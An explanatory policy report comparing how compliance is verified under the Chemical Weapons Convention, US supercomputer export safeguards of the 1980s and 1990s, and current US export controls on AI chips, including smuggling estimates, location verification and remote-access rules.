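The inspected country cannot refuse the inspection, but it can delay access to the site for up to 120 hours after being notified. It may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention it must make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". The Council then considers the inspectors' report and may make the accusing country pay some of the cost if it decides that country abused the procedure.

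No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because quieter methods were enough. Trapp reports that before the Syrian case, governments usually settled concerns through private talks and technical help, and that this worked reasonably well, if slowly. But in the treaty's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations and neither resolved the matter nor requested an inspection.

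Fear of the consequences better explains why no member has requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors who found nothing might appear to clear a guilty country, and the accuser might have to expose its intelligence sources or face a retaliatory request. According to Trapp, governments considered a request over Syria too politically risky and worried that a botched first attempt would damage the procedure. In 2013, the Council gave members an even stronger right, allowing them to name suspect sites in Syria for inspection without a vote that could stop it. No member used that right either, so the Council's power to block inspections cannot be the main explanation.

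The fighting in Ukraine would also make an inspection difficult. RUSI says another member could probably request one on Ukrainian territory, but inspectors at the front would need a ceasefire and support from both sides, and the attacker could destroy evidence before they arrived. RUSI suggests supervising sample collection remotely, as OPCW inspectors did by satellite link in Libya in 2018, but expects Russia to object.

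Governments can also act outside the OPCW. The United States, Britain and France launched airstrikes a week after the Douma attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. In 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Sudan over alleged chemical attacks, and Sudan complained that Washington had bypassed the OPCW, according to Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. Human Rights Watch called for an investigation that could include a challenge inspection, MyJoyOnline reported. The United States instead added further sanctions in July 2026, according to *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026).

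A more optimistic explanation is that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating. It may have done so in some countries, but it did not persuade Syria to give up its undeclared bombs.

### Did exceptions or concealment do more harm?

Trapp dates the collapse of cooperation at the OPCW to the use of sarin and chlorine in Syria, and says the Salisbury attack deepened the split. For its first 15 years, the Executive Council made nearly all its decisions by consensus. After the attacks, members divided along political lines and could not agree on a final document at their 2018 review conference. The Moscow siege caused a long legal dispute but no comparable split. This evidence suggests that hidden weapons and open violations damaged confidence more than the exceptions did. Members often disagreed about whom to blame, and a simpler rule would not have settled that.

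There is still a good case that the exceptions weakened the ban. Police stocks make tear gas available to armies, and soldiers who know it from riot control may not think of it as a chemical weapon. Its use can then become routine, as Ukraine's count of 14,000 cases suggests. Schelling's warning about a rule that permits "some gas" applies here. The treaty draws its line at warfare, but governments do not always agree on what counts as warfare, as the American exceptions and the Moscow siege show.

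The case for permitted uses is strongest for industry. Companies would have fought a treaty that banned widely used chemicals such as phosgene and chlorine outright. Instead, their governments gained a right to use listed chemicals for peaceful purposes and accepted a duty to admit inspectors, which a summary from the American Chemical Society describes as parts of the same article. The preamble of the Chemical Weapons Convention also promises to promote free trade in chemicals for permitted purposes. Since 2000, the treaty has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, which gives those countries a commercial reason to join and accept inspections.

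Gaining access for inspectors does not justify every exception to the ban. Permitting industrial chemicals let inspectors into thousands of factories, but permitting tear gas for police did not let them inspect police stocks. Negotiators may have needed the policing exception to get governments to sign, but they could have required those governments to declare how many tear gas grenades they held.

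## Supercomputer exports: checking how a machine is used after delivery

In the 1980s the United States began selling supercomputers to countries it did not fully trust. A computer that forecasts the weather can also help design a missile, and unlike a chemical reactor, it holds no physical residue of past work. American officials therefore required buyers to run only approved kinds of work. To check this, they arranged for people to monitor a few of the most powerful machines on site. For hundreds of less powerful ones, they relied on a visit after delivery, which often did not take place.

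### The weather computer in New Delhi

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (December 1986) reports that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, or over six of the ten days. But the machine could also help to design nuclear weapons or break codes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and the Soviet Union was its main arms supplier.

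Talks about safeguards stalled for a year. The United States wanted American staff to operate the computer and wanted unannounced inspections, and India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty. By the end of 1986 the United States had reportedly dropped both, though the two governments kept the terms secret.

India and the United States also disagreed about the model. India asked for the Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors, but in October 1987 it settled for the X-MP/14, which had one. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that the price was $20 million and that India said it would use the machine for monsoon and farm research. The weaker model was itself a safeguard, because it limited what anyone could gain by misusing the machine, even if no supervisor noticed.

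The forecasting center in New Delhi, NCMRWF, dates the computer's inauguration to March 25, 1989. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the United States imposed strict conditions and kept the machine under direct American security until 1994. This is hard to reconcile with the concessions reported in 1986. The final terms may have been tougher than the tentative ones, or Americans may have guarded the computer without operating it.

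Some evidence suggests that the supervision worked. In May 1992, the Times of India reported that the center had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The manufacturer, Cray Research, which was trying to sell India another machine at the time, cited the story as proof that its safeguards were sufficient (Auerbach, 1993, *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*). The engineers had asked for permission, so the incident does not show whether supervisors would have noticed missile work disguised as weather forecasting.

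### The second sale

In about 1990, Cray built another X-MP, number 1205, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The Bush administration spent two years arguing about how to keep it from being used for nuclear weapons and missiles, and in December 1992 India gave up on the $10 million purchase. Auerbach reports that by March 1993 Cray was using the computer to test spare parts in a Wisconsin factory. Its technology was 11 years old, and nobody else wanted to buy it.

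India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small processors that were easy to buy. The latest version was supposedly 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered. A Param cost $350,000, and the 14 buyers included two research institutes in Russia. India could use the machines in its nuclear program or sell them to anyone without American monitoring.

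The Param was probably worse than the figure of 28 suggests. One of the engineers who moved weather programs onto it from the Delhi Cray said that it gave inexact results and did not run reliably. He had since gone to work for Cray's new owner. The head of the Param project replied that the programs had been written for a Cray and that his machine had still met the required standard. Martin and Raghuram quote both men, each of whom had a commercial interest in the dispute.

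Americans drew opposite lessons. A Cray official complained that the government had in effect created a competitor. Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to nuclear proliferation, said India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy, because a country's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell it an assault rifle. His comparison fits the most advanced Crays, which were far more powerful than any Param, better than it fits the old model India had ordered. The policy did not last long. In 1996 another American company, Digital Equipment, shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in Bangalore, according to US officials cited in The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

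### How a safeguard plan worked

The terms for Delhi were secret, but the US Commerce Department later published the conditions it could attach to such sales. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) lists 36 of them. Officials chose which ones to apply to each sale, and the buyer signed a security safeguard plan promising to follow them. Under the full set, a scientist at a university who wanted to run a new rainfall model would have gone through five stages:

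1. **Approval.** A panel of experts from the university's departments reviewed the request. Security staff decided whether the scientist was an acceptable user and issued a password.
2. **Development.** The scientist could write and test the program with limited computing resources, and security staff could inspect it at any time.
3. **Certification.** Before the program could use the computer's full power, the security staff and the manufacturer's representatives had to certify that it matched an approved use. After that, nobody could change it without their permission.
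4. **Running.** The computer recorded how each job behaved, so that staff could build a statistical profile of the program. They could suspend a job while it was running and examine its output.
5. **Review.** Security staff inspected the usage logs every day and kept them for at least a year. Together with the manufacturer's representatives, they also wrote monthly reports.

The third stage addressed software changes after an inspection by requiring a new certificate for each new version. The fourth gave some protection against mistakes by the certifiers, since a rainfall model that suddenly took twice as long or used memory in a new way would at least be a reason to ask questions.

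The weak point was that the security staff who could stop a job worked for the buyer, so a government that wanted to cheat could have told them to let a prohibited job run. Several other conditions made this harder. The manufacturer's representatives had to be present when staff created accounts or certified programs, and only the representatives could see or change the operating system's source code. An independent consultant, whom both governments had to approve, audited the site every three months at the buyer's expense. The buyer also had to admit American inspectors at short notice at least once a year.

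The manufacturer also kept some leverage. It did all the maintenance, controlled the spare parts, and stored as few of them as possible on site. If the buyer broke the rules, the US government could block further shipments of parts. An AI developer that has handed over a model's weights has no similar leverage over the buyer.

### The supercomputer policeman

An IBM employee, Zaphiris Christidis, described doing this work in an interview with The Next Platform. IBM had sent him to China to tune weather programs at the national meteorological agency. The export license for a powerful new machine required a US citizen to check its logs, so he also became what he called a "supercomputer policeman". The logs recorded details of every job, such as the program's name and how long it ran. Each quarter he sorted the jobs by user and type, compiled statistics and sent a report to IBM's Washington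 office, which passed it to the government. He never found anything that looked suspicious.

As Christidis pointed out, nobody doing secret weapons work would label the file as a nuclear explosion. He knew weather programs well, so he could probably tell whether a job looked like one. An auditor without that background would have had little evidence except the file's name. Even an expert would depend on the logs being complete, which is why the American rules tried to keep the operating system under the manufacturer's control.

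Other buyers faced stricter physical controls. When the Hong Kong Observatory bought a Cray, the United States required 24-hour camera surveillance and let only a few officers with security clearance use the machine, according to Tech Monitor. The rules barred Chan Chik-cheung, a senior forecaster at the observatory, from touching it. Chan accepted that the Americans had a point, since a computer that can model the atmosphere can also model a nuclear bomb. Cameras that record who enters the room can't show which of these the computer is modeling.

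The standard plan became less demanding over time. Under the version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, the buyer's security staff check programs and logs, and the manufacturer does not have to keep anyone on site. The buyer must keep two years of records and still has to admit American inspectors at short notice. According to CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the regulations, license applications for some computer exports still have to include a safeguard plan.

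### Checking hundreds of computers

In January 1996, the United States relaxed its export rules for less powerful machines. Civilian buyers in 50 countries of concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel, could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a license, while military buyers needed a license for anything above 2,000. The exporter had to determine whether a buyer was civilian or military. Seventeen computers soon went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine, according to *Export Controls* (1998) by GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress.

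Congress responded in late 1997 by requiring exporters to give notice of each sale above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. It also required the Commerce Department to carry out an end-use check on every such computer, officially called a post-shipment verification. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) describes the process:

1. The exporter notified the Commerce Department, and officials from several agencies had ten days to object. Of 938 notices in about 13 months, 828 went ahead without a license.
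2. After delivery, the department sent someone to see the computer. This was either a commercial officer from the local embassy or one of two enforcement agents on a two- to three-week trip, during which they visited several buyers.
3. The visitor read the serial number and, if possible, found out whether anyone had upgraded the machine. If the buyer had sold it, the visitor asked where it had gone.
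4. The visitor asked what the computer was doing, who could use it remotely and for what purpose.
5. The visitor looked for signs of military ownership or weapons work, including security that seemed too strict for a commercial site.
6. If the visitor had seen the computer and nothing contradicted the license or the exemption from needing one, the department recorded the check as favorable. If something did, its investigators could open a case.

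The fifth step was awkward for some buyers, because a safeguard plan could require guards and a locked building. A visitor would have needed to know which conditions applied before treating tight security as suspicious.

Most of the checks did not happen. The figures for the first year, from November 1997 to November 1998, were:

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
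|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China accounted for two-thirds of the unchecked computers. It allowed no checks until June 1998, so 105 machines could not be checked. It then agreed to some checks, but another 82 machines arrived without the Chinese certificate that the new arrangement required.

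The arrangement gave the Americans little power to check how the computers were used. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), testimony by a GAO official, lists its terms. China could refuse any request and choose the date of any visit. A Chinese ministry would do the checking, and American officials could attend only if invited. Checks had to take place within six months of the computer's arrival. A buyer could therefore run weather forecasts for six months and then switch to missile design without risking an inspection.

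### Location and use

The Commerce Department reported that all 104 completed checks were favorable. That count excluded an unfinished check, which had found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers illegally to a military buyer. The case also shows that visits worked well for detecting this kind of violation, since it is fairly easy to recognize that a computer that should be in a bank is on an army base.

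It was much harder to check how a computer was used. In its 1998 report, GAO concluded that the visits confirmed where a machine was but not what it was doing. Experts at the government's nuclear laboratories said that a buyer could easily hide a computer's use, and that the visiting officials lacked the computer training to notice. A specialist could learn more by examining the machine's internal data, but this would be expensive and intrusive.

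A hypothetical example shows how little 104 favorable results would mean in that case. If 5 percent of buyers were misusing their computers, and a visit to one of them had a 10 percent chance of revealing it, each check would have a 0.5 percent chance of finding misuse. The chance that all 104 checks would find nothing is 0.995^104, or about 59 percent.

Reading the logs would have helped, because an accurate log lets inspectors check every job run since their last visit. Christidis could include a program in his statistics without being present when it ran. The government had reserved extensive inspection powers in its licenses but was barely using them. Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did. They had also made no short-notice visits, did no remote monitoring, and considered it the exporter's job to monitor the safeguard plans.

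Later reviews found similar problems. In 2004, GAO reviewed end-use checks for all kinds of dual-use exports. Commerce had approved 7,680 licenses for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and completed checks on 428 of them, about 6 percent. Officials often did not check whether buyers were following the license conditions, and some buyers did not know the conditions.

The Validated End-User program, which the Commerce Department opened to Chinese companies in 2007, moved much of the scrutiny to before the sale. The department examined a company once, and the company could then import specified goods without a license for each shipment. This makes sense if the main risk is choosing the wrong customer, but a trusted customer can also change how it uses a machine. In 2008, GAO reviewed the program, focusing on chipmaking equipment, and found that the United States had no specific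 agreement with China allowing U.S. officials to visit the approved companies.

### Linking weaker computers

Both kinds of checking applied only to computers above a certain speed, so buyers could avoid both by linking slower ones. A weather program, for example, can divide the atmosphere into blocks and give each computer one block. The computers work at the same time and regularly exchange temperature, pressure and wind values along the edges of their blocks.

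How much this helps depends on the task. If a fraction f of the work can be divided among n computers, and the rest has to run on one, the combined system is faster than a single computer by a factor of:

1 / [(1 − f) + f/n]

This formula is called Amdahl's law, after the American computer designer Gene Amdahl. If 95 percent of the work can be divided among 100 computers, the system is only about 17 times as fast as one computer. If 99.9 percent can be divided, it is about 91 times as fast. The formula leaves out the time the computers spend exchanging data, so real systems are slower than these figures suggest.

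Even with these losses, linked computers exceeded the export limits. By August 2000 the United States required a license to export any computer above 28,000 MTOPS to countries such as China and Russia. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had already built systems of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. It concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective and the MTOPS measure was out of date. One computing center in India advertised its own design for linked workstations while it was on the American list of buyers suspected of involvement with weapons of mass destruction.

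Los Alamos, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, also told GAO that linked systems were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. This work would slow a weapons program but probably wouldn't stop one with enough engineers.

Two years earlier, GAO had been more optimistic about export controls. It criticized the Stanford University study on which the government had based its 1996 rules, saying the study lacked good evidence that many computers were uncontrollable. It also found that countries such as China could not easily buy unrestricted machines from anyone else. Both findings can be right, because a country that could not buy a finished supercomputer abroad could still buy the processors and build one. Even India's Param ran on American microprocessors.

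The government kept raising its limit as ordinary computers got faster. For civilian buyers in China, the limit rose from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 28,000 in August 2000. According to the Federal Register (2006), the government stopped using MTOPS in 2006, partly because of the growth of linked systems, and concentrated on specialized high-end machines that it thought it could still control. Buyers can also evade thresholds for chemicals by splitting up purchases, but they still have to bring the chemicals together somewhere, whereas computers can work together over a network. Rules on AI chips now have to take this into account.

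### The price of staying with the machine

Supervisors who stay with a computer can notice a change of use when it happens, but constant supervision was affordable only while supercomputers were rare and expensive. Watching one machine around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. If each person costs $50,000 a year, the annual total is about $210,000, which is 2 percent of the price of a $10 million Cray but 60 percent of the price of a $350,000 Param. Supervising all 390 computers exported in the first year of checks would have taken more than 1,600 people.

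Governments, including US allies, also disliked having foreign officials in their computer rooms. Britain, France and Germany did the end-use checks themselves and sent Washington the results, rather than letting American officials carry them out. The United States could accept that from allies, but a Chinese ministry's check on a Chinese buyer gave it much less assurance.

The conditions also reduced sales, and India responded by building machines that nobody supervised. Martin and Raghuram report that India's main nuclear research center and a defense research body had developed their own supercomputers because the United States would not let them use a Cray. Even if American supervision kept all weapons calculations off the Delhi weather computer, India could therefore have run them on other machines. Christidis's clean reports from Beijing have the same limitation, because a Chinese weapons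 laboratory would have had little reason to run its programs on a machine whose logs an American was reading.

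## AI chip exports: performance limits, end-use conditions and location checks

The United States, which once struggled to supervise a few hundred exported supercomputers, now has to keep track of AI chips that Nvidia and other American companies sell by the million. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, applies three kinds of rules to these chips and needs different information to enforce each one.

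| Type of rule | Example | What an officer must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by performance and destination | Nvidia's most powerful chips may not go to China | Which chip it is and which country it is in |
| License tied to the user and the use | Approved Chinese buyers may have the less powerful H200, but not for military work | Who controls the buyer, who uses the chip and for what |
| Limit on remote access | A data center abroad needs a license to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Who the customer is, how much computing it gets and sometimes what for |

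The ban is formally a license requirement too, but BIS presumes that it will refuse.

### Calculating the performance limit

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 counts each step as two operations. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the formula includes b to keep a chip from scoring twice as high just because its maker quotes its 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed.

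Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 495 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs about 990 trillion, which gives the same TPP.

Since October 2023, exporting a data center chip to China has required a license if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also needs one if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, Nvidia could have split an H100's circuits among four chips with a TPP of about 3,950 each, and the buyer could have reconnected them.

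A performance limit on chip exports is about as easy to check as any rule on computing. An officer can read the chip's model number and look up its specifications, and a laboratory can test the chip if anyone doubts them.

### Chips designed to fit under it

A precise limit also lets sellers design chips that fall just below it. The first version of the rule, from October 2022, applied only to chips that both reached the performance limit of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between its chips.

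| Chip | TPP | Speed of links to other chips | How it stood under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB a second | Over the 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB a second | Under the 2022 limit on links |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB a second | Under the 2022 limit on links |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB a second | Under the 2023 limits |

BIS dropped its link-speed test in 2023, which put the A800 and H800 over the limit. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 were below the nearest limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The H20 calculated far more slowly than an H100 but had faster memory, which often matters more for inference. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 as well, and that summer it agreed to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

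Nvidia sold these chips openly and within the limits, so no inspection was needed. BIS could verify compliance with its rule, but the rule did not cover everything BIS was worried about.

### The terms for selling to China

In January 2026, the government went further and eased licensing for the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, but the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds the TPP limit at about 36,000.

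Some of the license conditions are easy to check. An independent US laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must confirm the chip's technical capabilities, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Under the Federal Register text, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s to those American customers, it could ship up to 200,000 to China and Macau, and an officer could check the numbers from invoices.

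Other conditions are harder to verify. The exporter must show that sales to China will not take factory capacity that would otherwise have made similar or better chips for Americans, so an officer has to judge what the factory would have done without the order. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. According to PolicyRisk, the exporter must also verify restrictions on remote access and on transfers of model weights, and give BIS a list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia or six other places. That list could be out of date within minutes if the buyer creates a new account. The ban on military uses also applies.

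Few H200 sales now test these conditions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips. Congress may soon put part of the ban into law. As of December 4, leaders of both chambers had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill. The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

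Since July 10, a rule from BIS (2026) has let the government of the United Arab Emirates and US-approved companies there import advanced chips without a license. As with the trusted Chinese buyers of 2007, US officials do most of their checking before the sale.

### How many chips got through

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He said that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules.

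Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled to China vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis now says that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling, so that would be roughly a million H100s, or fewer chips if many were newer models that use more power. The two estimates may be compatible, since the first covers only 2024 and the second is a running total.

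Prosecutors have charged people over only a small part of this. In November 2025, they accused four people in Florida of sending 400 A100s to China. A month later, the Justice Department announced a case in Texas involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, perhaps 4,000 or 5,000 chips. The largest case came in March 2026, when the department charged three people with illegally sending servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC story by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. At around $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 67,000 chips, or about 7 percent of a million.

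BIS has few people to look for the rest. Its total budget in fiscal year 2025 was about $191 million, and it had about a dozen export control officers abroad. In the early 2020s it carried out between 1,000 and 1,500 end-use checks a year, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. If it had used 1,500 checks a year for AI chips and inspected one eight-chip server each time, it would have seen 12,000 chips a year.

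That comparison is a little unfair, because large buyers keep thousands of chips in one building and an officer can check a sample. Suppose a data center has bought 10,000 chips and secretly sent 500 of them to China. If an officer asks to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. A single visit could therefore be enough to detect the diversion, as long as the chips on the racks are real. In the $2.5 billion case, prosecutors alleged that the defendants set up dummy servers to fool auditors.

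### Checking where a chip is

A dummy server can carry a copied label, but it cannot do what the real chip does. This is the idea behind location verification, which works in five steps:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip.
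4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.
5. Servers in other places do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within all of their limits.

The fourth step uses the fact that signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. If the delay is T seconds, the signal has gone there and back, so over fiber the greatest possible distance in kilometers is:

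200,000 × T / 2

If the signal travels through optical fiber, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds is no more than 300 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber. Even a radio link, which can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, would need about 17 milliseconds, and a smuggler could only add to that delay.

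A quick answer is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because the network may be busy or the cable may take a long route. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That accuracy would require unexplained delays to total less than about a third of a millisecond.

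That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but may not be near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a server checking chips there would have to be close to them and get quick replies to rule out that they had been moved into China.

The most serious weakness is the secret key. If a smuggler could extract it from a chip, a small computer in Singapore could use it to answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen, and every measurement would look right. The key is hard to extract, but the smuggler has the chip and can take as long as necessary. Someone could also disconnect the chip, so BIS would have to decide how long a chip may go without responding before anyone investigates. If 1 percent of 100,000 legally held chips were offline for repairs, BIS would have 1,000 false alarms to investigate.

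### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

On November 30, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and combines signal delay with data from the servers to check whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia will also send inspectors to some sites (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement.

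The software should make it harder for new customers to resell chips secretly, because Nvidia will notice when a chip stops reporting. It will do little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install it. Nvidia would also decide which missing chips to investigate, and it has a commercial interest in keeping its customers.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. It is another of the bills due to go into the defense package. The draft described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) allows three methods: inspecting facilities, obtaining formal statements from companies, or having chips answer location signals. These methods are far from equally reliable, because a smuggler would readily sign a false statement that its chips are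 still in Malaysia.

It is disputed whether the strictest method is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to impose Fleet Intelligence on customers, which suggests that Foster was right about the basic technology, although software that customers install is easier to defeat than a function built into the chip. Sputnik reports that three companies that endorsed the bill in June develop location technology and acknowledged that they would benefit.

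### Renting a chip instead of buying it

Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is. A chip in Malaysia that responds to the check in one millisecond will do so whether a Malaysian hospital or a Chinese AI developer is using it.

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips legally rented time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* explains. Singapore-based Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the computing to Chinese technology companies. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap in export controls to a January 2009 BIS opinion that selling computing over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

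BIS required a license to send chips to a Chinese company's own data center abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated in May that the requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, wherever the chips go. But a Chinese company could avoid the requirement by renting from a data center someone else owned.

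BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, narrows the gap. It requires a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers data centers that take on such customers later. Existing providers have 90 days to get a license. Separately, exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license because BIS considers those countries likely places for diversion, though American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions.

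"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s or 333 B200s, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that work together as a unit over a network. BIS has thus learned from the linked workstations of the 1990s, but it now has to know how data centers are connected as well as what is in them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether their sites would count as linked, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. A Chinese company might stay under the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. It could not easily train one model on all of them, but it could use them to serve a finished model to customers.

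An officer enforcing the limit would need contracts, ownership records and logs of which customer used which chips. The customer might be a new company in Singapore owned by a holding company elsewhere. The officer would also have to show what the supplier knew, since the license requirement depends on it. BIS has shifted much of this work to industry by requiring data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers.

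The rule also has a purpose-based exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show someone. A large Chinese internet company that runs recommender systems and develops chatbots could use the same rented chips for both. If it rents 5,000 chips for recommendations and trains a language model on them at night, the contract, the customer and the location will all appear to comply. Someone would have to monitor what the chips are running to detect the training.

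Early signs suggest that the rule has had an effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out. The delays and cancellations show that companies took the rule seriously, but not yet that BIS can catch a customer who hides. BIS may also be a reluctant enforcer. Its announcement (BIS, 2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as evidence that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

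The rule does not keep trained models from being exported. It formally repealed an unenforced 2025 regulation, and with it a separate export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia before anyone objects can download the weights and run the model in China.

### Do leaky controls still work?

Supporters of the controls argue that they can keep developers from getting enough chips to train a frontier model, even if some chips are smuggled through. A laboratory can make use of a single smuggled chip, but training a frontier model can take 100,000 or more, with fast connections between them and housed at one site or a few. If they are H100s, 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts of power. Smugglers deliver in batches, charge extra and offer no warranty. Even a million chips might not be enough for a leading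 developer if they were spread across many buyers, since 50 companies sharing them equally would get 20,000 each.

This argument was stronger when the estimates were lower. Smuggling 10,000 chips a year could hardly have supported a single large training run, but if a million have been smuggled in total, a developer with a tenth of them would have enough for one. Who has the chips therefore matters as much as how many there are, and estimates in gigawatts measure only the quantity.

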